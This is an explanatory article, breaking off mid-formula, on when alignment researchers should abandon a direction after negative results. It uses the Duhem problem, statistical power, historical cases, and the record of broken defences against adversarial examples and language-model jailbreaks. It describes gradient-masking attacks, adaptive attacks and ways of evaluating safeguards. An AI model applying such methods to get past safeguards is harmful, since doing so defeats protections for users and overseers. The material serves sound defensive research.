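# When to abandon an alignment research direction after negative results

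## What a negative result can rule out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. In much of this work, researchers propose a method, such as a way to tell from a neural network's internal state whether it is answering honestly, and then test it experimentally. Often the result is negative, meaning that the method fails, does no better than a simpler one, or cannot do what its inventors claimed. Someone then has to decide whether to continue. Alignment researchers have faced that decision about defences against manipulated inputs, several techniques for explaining what a network computes, schemes in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and at least one whole theoretical programme.

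After a negative result, a team can stop too early and lose an idea that would have worked with stronger models or fewer bugs, or stop too late and spend years on an idea that cannot work. The right choice depends mostly on what caused the failure. An approach failure comes from the idea itself, so better tools or larger models would not fix it. A tool or scale failure comes from weak models, poor data, bugs or immature instruments, and later work could fix it. The two usually look the same at first. It becomes clear only later whether the result is durable, meaning that it still holds when researchers test it with newer methods and models.

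### Implementations, methods and directions

A failed experiment is first of all a failure of one implementation, meaning one piece of code, trained on one dataset and applied to one model with one choice of settings. The implementation is an instance of a method, which other people could build differently. The method belongs to a research direction, a broader line of work with a shared goal and approach.

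Suppose a team wants to detect dishonest answers and trains a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input) whether some property is present. The probe does badly. The team may have taken the activations from the wrong layer, or half the training labels may have been wrong. Another team could fix either fault and keep the method. It is also possible that no probe of this form works, because the activations do not encode honesty in a way that such a simple classifier can pick up. Even then, researchers could use other methods to pursue the same direction, detecting dishonesty from inside the model.

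A failed experiment is evidence against a method, or against a whole research direction, only if the cause of the failure would also affect the other ways of pursuing it. If a probe for dishonesty fails because its training labels were bad, that is not evidence against a probe trained on good labels. But if models had no internal trace of their own dishonesty, every method of looking for one would fail, and so would the research direction. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide, because ten failed probes trained on the same bad labels provide little more evidence than one.

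### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906, why it is so hard to find the cause of a failure. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, a physicist also has to rely on other theories about the instruments, the materials and the meaning of the readings. If the prediction fails, logic shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these theories is false, but not which.

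One of Duhem's examples is an optical experiment by Otto Wiener. F. E. Neumann had held that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a beam and its reflection should together produce alternating light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among many other things, that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist who measured intensity by potential energy instead could accept Wiener's observation and keep Neumann's hypothesis. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, not to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and check each wheel.

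An alignment experiment rests on a similar group of assumptions: the code works as intended, the labels are right, the model is capable enough to show the behaviour in question, and the proxy task (a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal) resembles that goal closely enough. A negative result counts against the combination of these assumptions and the idea being tested.

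Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that defenders of an idea cannot blame their tools forever. Even if no experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, it does not follow that some adjustment elsewhere will always rescue it. Sometimes, though, the rescue is correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune (Gershman, 2019).

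### An illustrative calculation

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) discusses how to compute the change in each hypothesis's probability when an experiment tests several hypotheses at once. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

A team gives an approach a 40% chance of working. If the approach works, the test comes out positive 80% of the time with adequate tools and 10% of the time with inadequate tools. If the approach does not work, the test comes out positive 5% of the time with either kind of tools. The team runs the test and gets a negative result.

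Say the team was 90% sure of its tools. The chance of a negative result, if the approach works, is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the approach does not work, the chance is 0.95. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the approach works:

(0.4 × 0.27) / (0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

If the team had thought its tools only 20% likely to be adequate, the 0.27 would become 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, and the 40% would fall only to about 35%. The same calculation gives the new probability that the tools were adequate. It also gives the effect of a second negative result with the same tools, assuming that, given whether the tools are adequate, luck in one run is independent of luck in the other.

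| Tools adequate, before the test | Approach works, after one negative result | Tools adequate, after one negative result | Approach works, after a second negative result with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 100% | 3% |
| 90% | 16% | 86% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
| 20% | 35% | 15% | 33% |

The bottom row, where the team doubts its tools, is the most worrying case. A second failure there lowers confidence in the approach only from 35% to 33%, so repeating the experiment is nearly a waste of time. Checking the tools is far more informative. If the check raises the team's confidence in them from 20% to 90%, the existing negative result lowers confidence in the approach to 16% without another test.

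A team can abuse this reasoning to protect a favored idea by holding a low opinion of its tools, especially if it forms that opinion after the result. Philosophers have also criticized the standard Bayesian solution itself. Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that it begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian solution. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejects the Bayesian treatment altogether. She argues that scientists often solve Duhem problems by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately rather than by consulting their degrees of belief. In practice the two approaches are fairly close here, since the table shows how much depends on the state of the tools, and Mayo recommends checking it. Software makes this easier than it was for Duhem's physicist, because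 a researcher can often swap out one component and run everything else unchanged.

### Five kinds of negative result

How much a failure rules out also depends on the type of result. Five types recur in alignment research.

A counterexample is a single case in which a claimed property does not hold. It refutes a universal claim outright. If a developer claims that no input of a certain kind can make a classifier fail, one such input that does disproves the claim, and better tools won't change that. The same input is almost no evidence against a claim about average performance. Counterexamples matter especially in security because an attacker who finds one can reuse it. But they directly reveal a flaw only in a particular implementation, so after the developer patches it, someone has to test whether the next version has another.

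A sanity check tests for a property that any working version of a method must have. A thermometer that gives the same reading in ice water and boiling water is not measuring temperature, even if the reading is plausible. Failing such a check shows that the method, as built, does not measure what its users supposed, and it undercuts earlier findings that relied on the method. It does not rule out a better version of the method. Passing is only weak evidence that the method works, since an inaccurate thermometer can also give a higher reading in hotter water.

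An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing meeting certain assumptions can achieve a certain goal. Within those assumptions, more data, more computing power and cleverer engineering make no difference. The remaining doubt is whether the systems people build satisfy the assumptions, and whether the practical goal requires exactly what the theorem rules out or an approximation would do.

Lack of progress is the weakest of the five, because there is no single finding to examine. An approach failure could explain why a group worked on a problem for years without getting the results it hoped for, but so could a small team, a missing tool or a problem that is merely hard. Failed attempts that share a weakness are also not independent evidence, as in the last column of the table. Lack of progress does show how much this group achieved for its effort with the tools it had, which can be a good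 reason to spend next year on something else even if the idea may still be true.

The remaining kind is a null result against a baseline, where a new method does not measurably outperform the simpler method it is compared with. At best, this shows that any advantage on this task is smaller than some stated size. Whether it shows even that is a statistical question that researchers often get wrong.

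### Null results, power and positive controls

"No significant difference" can mean either that the researchers measured precisely and found a difference close to zero, or that their measurement was too rough to show anything. The p-value, the statistic usually reported, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) points out that a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour.

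Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power misses a real effect of that size one time in five. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, eLife, 2024) examines what happens when scientists ignore power. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, included 15 effects that the original studies had reported as null. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that standard. Pawel and colleagues note that a replication of a null result can meet it simply by being too small to detect an effect.

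They reanalyzed the same 15 pairs with an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers first fix a margin, the largest effect they will treat as no effect. They then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the measured effect lies within that margin on both sides of zero. If it does, they may claim that the effect is absent for practical purposes, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. Suppose a new monitoring method must beat a baseline by two percentage points to be worth adopting. If the measured difference is zero, an interval from −1 to +1 rules out a worthwhile gain, while an interval from −9 to +9 rules out very little, even though both results are "null".

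With a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 cancer-biology pairs showed an absent effect in both studies. The other 11 were inconclusive. Pawel and colleagues would have needed a margin of more than two standard deviations to count 11 pairs as successes again, and 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. They also computed Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. Only one pair reached a factor of 3 in both studies. The two methods can disagree. One original study had 514 observations and its replication 1,153, enough to show that the effects were within the margin but not exactly zero. Someone choosing between a new method and a baseline normally needs to know whether the difference is within the margin.

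Null results can be useful evidence that an effect is absent. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, reanalysed 43 null results from a leading medical journal and found that on average they gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect. The strength of that evidence varied a good deal, and sample size predicted it better than the p-value did. In an AI experiment, the sample size that matters for a general claim about a method is the number of models and datasets, which may be only two models and three datasets even when the test set holds thousands of questions.

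Collecting more data reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the test cannot detect the effect. It only narrows the confidence interval around a false zero. Researchers can check for this problem with a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. For example, a team that searches a model for hidden goals and finds none can train a second model to have a hidden goal and run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted goal, the first result is little evidence that the original model has no hidden goals.

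### Palmer's search for stomach bacteria

Medicine has a damaging example of a large study without such a safeguard. In the first half of the twentieth century, several investigators reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs, and some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954, E. D. Palmer examined 1,140 stomach biopsies and found no spiral bacteria. He concluded that the bacteria seen earlier were contaminants from the mouth that had multiplied after death or near ulcers.

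Later studies found the bacteria that Palmer had missed. Warren and Marshall (1983), in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis*, reported them in about half of routine biopsies at an Australian hospital, and the next year they found them in 58 of 100 patients. Rollason, Stone and Rhodes (1984), in *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*, found them in 42% of 310 biopsies in England. At that rate, nearly 480 of Palmer's specimens should have been positive, so his sample was large enough. He probably missed the bacteria because he used the routine tissue stain, haematoxylin and eosin, which leaves them hard to see, instead of the silver stain that shows them clearly. This explanation is unproven, and Marshall wrote in *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a history of the subject, that one can only guess at how the error arose.

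Palmer could have used monkey stomach tissue as a positive control, because in 1938 J. L. Doenges had found spiral bacteria in all 43 of the monkeys he examined. A control is less informative the less it resembles the target, and this one would have been imperfect. The animal bacteria are longer than the human kind and live in a different part of the stomach, so a stain might show them and still miss the human kind.

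Historians cited in Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* say Palmer's paper set the research back by as much as 30 years. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the study had more influence than its rigour justified and that the hypothesis still deserved pursuit in the 1950s, though some philosophers think it was reasonable for scientists to drop it after such a large study. A tool failure also nearly misled Marshall and Warren, who won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Their laboratory discarded cultures after 48 hours, too soon for this organism, and failed to grow it from the first 34 patients. The bacteria grew only when the 35th patient's plates stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend.

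### Minsky and Papert's theorems on perceptrons

An impossibility theorem does not rely on instruments that could be faulty, but people go wrong by applying its conclusion too broadly. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied an early kind of neural network. Each of their perceptrons has a set of simple detectors that respond to different parts of an image. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. They proved that if each detector covers only a small patch of the image, a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is connected, that is, all in one piece.

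The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. Figure A is disconnected. Changing only its left end gives B, and changing only its right end gives C, both of which are connected. Changing both ends gives D, which is disconnected. To classify A correctly, the perceptron must have a total no higher than the threshold. The change at the left end affects only the detectors near it, and must raise the total past the threshold for the perceptron to classify B correctly. The same is true of the right end and C. No detector covers both ends, so changing both raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The total for D is therefore above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies D as connected. The argument doesn't depend on how the perceptron learns its weights, so no amount of training can fix this.

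Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with more layers. They had no comparable theorem about these networks, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Neural network research shrank in the 1970s. Many people blamed the book, though Minsky and Papert later denied that it was the cause.

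Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams took up the problem in a 1985 report on how networks learn internal representations. Their procedure, now known as backpropagation, compares a network's output with the correct answer and passes the error back through the layers to adjust every weight, including those of the hidden units between input and output. Networks trained this way learned parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd or even), one of the problems Minsky and Papert had used to show the limits of perceptrons. They also learned to tell a T from a C in any position and in four orientations, which no comparison of distances between pairs of squares can do. Networks learning to add two-bit numbers got stuck about half the time, but one extra hidden unit fixed this. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem, but wrote that the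 earlier pessimism about multilayer learning "was misplaced". The theorem on connectedness still holds for every perceptron that meets its assumptions, but a network with trained hidden layers does not meet them.

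## Defences against adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives the wrong answer. Only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences against such inputs have lived up to their claims, according to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). The defences, the tests that first made them look good, and the goal of full robustness all had problems, but for different reasons.

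Like computer vision researchers, alignment researchers want a system to behave well on far more inputs than anyone can test. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) treats adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for alignment.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horse, ship and frog. Under the most common rule, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

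An attacker who has the network's weights usually searches for a harmful change by following the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change would raise the loss. The attacker shifts every value a little in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

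### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each image:

minimise over θ: the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

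The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. In practice, the developer attacks the current network, trains it on the altered images with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated network. With a typical ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the attack finds a harmful change but may miss a worse one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that the developer therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. Anyone who wants to know how robust the finished network is has to test it with attacks.

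### Ten ways to detect altered images

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. Two trained a network to tell altered images from natural ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, both caught about 98% of the images made by an attacker who did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together, as if they were a single network. They succeeded every time, with alterations only about a tenth larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

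Five of the ten methods gave no protection against an attacker who knew about them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Several that helped somewhat on handwritten digits did almost nothing on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who tested only on digits would have overestimated them.

Carlini and Wagner considered only one of the ten detection methods not completely broken. It ran the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Their first attack on it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They looked for the reason and found that the quantity they were optimising varied too much in size for gradient search to work well. After they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible, but had to be about five times larger than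 for an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

### Masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cast doubt on randomisation and other defences the following year. It examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network's weights, but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, which leave the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

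A defence can cause a gradient-based search to fail without removing the adversarial examples. The seven defences did this in three ways. Some included a step with no usable gradient. Some added randomness, so the gradient differed on every run. Others passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large.

| Defence | Images | What masked the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
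|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | A step without a usable slope | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | A step without a usable slope | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | A step without a usable slope, randomness | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | A very long computation | 9% |
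| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | A very long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the datasets and the size of the allowed changes differ. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its cascade variant kept only 15%, even though the allowed changes were half as large. The variant's developers had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16%, so Athalye and colleagues did not need to correct their claim.

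Thermometer encoding shows how a masked gradient misleads an evaluator. This defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes to the colour then have no effect, and a few cause a sudden jump. The inventors knew that ordinary gradient search would fail, so they built a special attack for the encoded images, which left the network with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and this reduced accuracy to 0%. When the inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

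Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding as a defence, considered a stronger attack that averages over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and cut the network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search is failing:

- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
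- An attacker without access to the network's weights does better than one with access.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs should be impossible if the search works properly, because the attacker with more steps, more access or more freedom could always copy the weaker one. They are easy to check, and sometimes the evidence is already in the original paper. In the thermometer encoding paper, altered images made on a different network, without the defended network's weights, cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. Several of the signs also appear in the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tells evaluators to assume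 that the attacker knows how the defence works.

### Thirteen failures despite better tests

Researchers improved their tests by using adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent a range of strategies, and broke all of them with existing techniques. They thought the remaining problem was methodological, because evaluators often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

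Two of the thirteen defences failed for fairly ordinary reasons. One used a separate detector for each class, and its inventors had tested it so carefully that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold. But their attack tried to fool all the wrong-class detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. This wasted most of the small change to the input that the rules allowed. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

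In the other case, the evaluation code left out a standard operation, taking the sign of the gradient. Two common ways of scoring an attack usually give success rates within a few points of each other, but here one gave 8.5% and the other more than 32%. The gap was a clue to the error, which Tramèr and colleagues found in the public code. Their own attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues refuted thirteen specific claims about how accurate particular networks remain under attack, but this does not mean that all the ideas behind these defences should be abandoned. They say that some of the techniques may improve robustness in another form. When they took apart a defence that masks and reconstructs images, they were surprised to find that the underlying classifier was slightly robust on its own.

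The case against gradient masking as a strategy is stronger. It hides adversarial examples from one kind of search without removing them, and a more careful implementation would only hide them better. The failure is therefore in the approach itself, rather than in a bug or a badly chosen objective. The strategy has also persisted. Near the bottom of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, is a 2020 defence designed to destroy useful gradients, with a best known robust accuracy of 7.4%.

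### One break and many failed attacks

Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be beaten, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A thousand failed attacks show only that those searches, with those settings, found nothing. A better search might succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

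A single adversarial example can refute a guarantee but not an average such as 47% robust accuracy. To challenge an average, a critic has to find a better attack that lowers it. Jung and Szyller (2026) draw this distinction in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They relabelled 1% of the training images, chosen because they were probably easy to attack, and trained a network adversarially with the wrong labels included. They then tried to restore the original answers with small changes to the images. This worked on 91% of the relabelled images that the network had learned, while a standard attack succeeded on only 37% of ordinary images. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because a mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, which makes it easier to push the network back to that answer. But it does show that a network with a respectable average can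 have some very weak spots.

Failed attacks are still evidence, but like any null result they count for little unless the search could have succeeded. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria lacked a positive control to check this. Zimmermann and colleagues built one for image classifiers. Their test has four steps:

1. Take an image and generate two groups of altered copies, one with changes well inside the allowed limit and one with changes exactly at the limit.
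2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer that gives the first group, along with the original image, one label and the second group another.
3. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image, so at least one certainly exists.
4. Run the original evaluation's attack on this modified network and see whether it finds one.

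An attack that fails to find the planted examples cannot support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with a similar number of tries, since a test that random guessing can pass is too easy to be informative. They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attack failed it in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious flaws in the evaluations of the other two and broke those defences as well. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

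In most of these cases, researchers' evaluations of defences suffered from a fixable tool failure. Whereas some tool failures lead researchers to abandon good ideas too early, this one led them to keep pursuing bad ones, because a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. No single attack program can fix this permanently because, as Tramèr and colleagues observe, for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. For example, under AutoAttack, the standard package that RobustBench uses, a method called MeanSparse recently had 75.28% robust accuracy, which would have put it in first place. A more suitable attack reduced this to 73.10%.

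Adversarial training has faced the same improving attacks and has kept most of its measured robustness. Athalye and colleagues found 47% accuracy in 2018, and RobustBench now lists a network trained by the same method at 44.04% under an almost identical perturbation limit. Failed attacks cannot prove that the figure will not fall further, but they are much better evidence than a developer's own test, because many capable people have tried to lower it with attacks that have worked on dozens of other defences.

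### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence avoids the asymmetry by replacing the search with a proof. For a given image, it gives a radius and guarantees that no change smaller than that radius will alter the network's classification, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to get such a guarantee is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A network gives each class a score and chooses the highest. Suppose that moving the image by a distance d can change the whole set of scores by at most L × d, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The lead of the top score over the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2 × L × d, so the answer cannot change within a distance of

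lead / (√2 × L)

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the top score had a lead of 10.2, but an attacker could eliminate it by moving the image a distance of about 0.07. The other network, built to have a Lipschitz constant L of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34. A large lead is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

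Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each one and takes a majority vote. A more lopsided vote gives a larger certified radius. The guarantee holds only with high probability because it is based on a sample of noisy copies, and each answer requires many runs of the network.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image, which would be certified everywhere but useless. An attacker can also alter an image before it reaches the classifier, and the resulting wrong answer may also be certified. The usual certificates do not cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

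The certified radii are also small. The distance in the formula combines the changes to all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74, so a radius of 0.24 covers only a small part of what the common rule allows. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the radii from randomised smoothing as typically smaller than the size of changes that people cannot see. RobustBench lists one network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% under the 8/255 rule, and that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

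Progress on larger networks has been slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still reports results on seven-layer networks and, for the hardest of its three image sets, uses a perturbation limit of 1/255. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of the older image networks.

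Certified defences are in one respect the most durable result in the field, because no cleverer attack can overturn a valid proof. The software that issues the certificates can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in the code of one widely used method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples existed. As with Minsky and Papert's theorem, even a valid proof is relevant only where its assumptions hold. These proofs assume that an attacker will make only tiny changes, which is often false outside the laboratory.

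### Whether scale would cure the problem

Adversarial training might have stalled simply because the networks and datasets were too small. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this directly. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, and fitted the resulting losses with formulas such as

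loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images were.

The formulas implied that the previous best network was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. With more computation, the team reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with about 71% for the previous best network.

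The long-range predictions were much less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of how much computation was used. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The record network had needed a little over 10^21. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is risky, and the experiments covered only one family of networks and one set of images. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, scaling the present method would not be a practical solution.

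Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the curve would level off below 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after an attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the same altered images. Assuming the humans would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing recognisable. Others looked like a different object after the attack, and most of the people gave them the same label as the network.

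Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the benchmark, which counts an answer as wrong even when it may be reasonable. Most of it comes from the network, which misclassified the other 1,902 images even though they were valid. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score only to 79.49%, compared with 96.46% for the humans. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from the research team are a small basis for estimating human ability.

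The table lists each year in which a method on RobustBench set a new record on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 rule.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 result still ranked first in April 2026, and Brau and colleagues still listed it as the best in October. Someone who gave up on robustness in 2018 because so many defences had been broken would have missed a gain of 30 percentage points. That gain came largely from more data, larger networks and better training within the same basic method. But progress has slowed, and the gains apply to one narrow kind of change to the input. Networks that resist it have only limited protection against other kinds.

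Salvatore and colleagues suggest why the problem has persisted. They estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images can vary. It is about 10 to 20 for natural pictures of one class. For an ordinary network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 by one measure and at least 500 by another. Nearly every image, including those that look like noise to a person, is therefore close to one that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, but even the most robust networks had a dimension far above that of natural pictures. This is a correlation supported by a simplified mathematical model, and the lower dimension could be a by-product of robust training. If they are right, a successor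 to adversarial training would have to shrink these sets far more than any present method does.

The evidence supports continuing to work on the goal, but suggests that scaling up the current method alone would achieve little. It also supports changing the benchmark, because even a perfect classifier would appear to fail if the target included invalid images.

### Defences for language models

In 2025, researchers re-tested twelve recent defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one, and most did far worse than in their original evaluations. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that researchers are in a worse position with language models than they were with image classifiers. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, and the attacker has to keep changes to the image within a numerical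 limit. People can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful, and there is no natural limit on what a user may type. Evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, so a defence that resembles the judge can get an excellent score even if it doesn't work. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress. Part of their argument is that if researchers cannot solve a small problem with exact rules, they have little hope of solving a larger one without such rules. They also report an opposing view that the problem may be easier for language models in one respect. A classifier has to give the right answer for every image, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour and can refuse when in doubt. However,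 a model that refuses too often is not much use.

A developer can also combine several imperfect safeguards, including probes that read the model's activations, to make successful attacks rare, though not impossible. Some researchers think that such probabilistic protection could be enough. One successful attack does not refute such a claim, but the developer has to measure the success rate against attackers who know about all the layers and adapt to them. Combining layers may add little protection, since Athalye and colleagues note, from experience with images, that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than the strongest one in it.

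## Saliency maps and the tests they failed

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an input most influenced a model's output. For example, it might show that a network detects disease in X-rays by looking at a hospital's watermark. Researchers have made these maps with almost the same gradient calculation that attackers use to find the small pixel changes most likely to fool an image classifier. The maps became very popular, and the papers that introduced one method, Grad-CAM, had more than 20,000 citations by the time of Müller's review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). But in 2018, researchers replaced much of a network with random numbers and found that some of the best-looking maps hardly changed.

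### How the maps are computed

If S is the classifier's score for the class of interest, such as "dog", the simplest map gives pixel i the value

| ∂S / ∂x_i |

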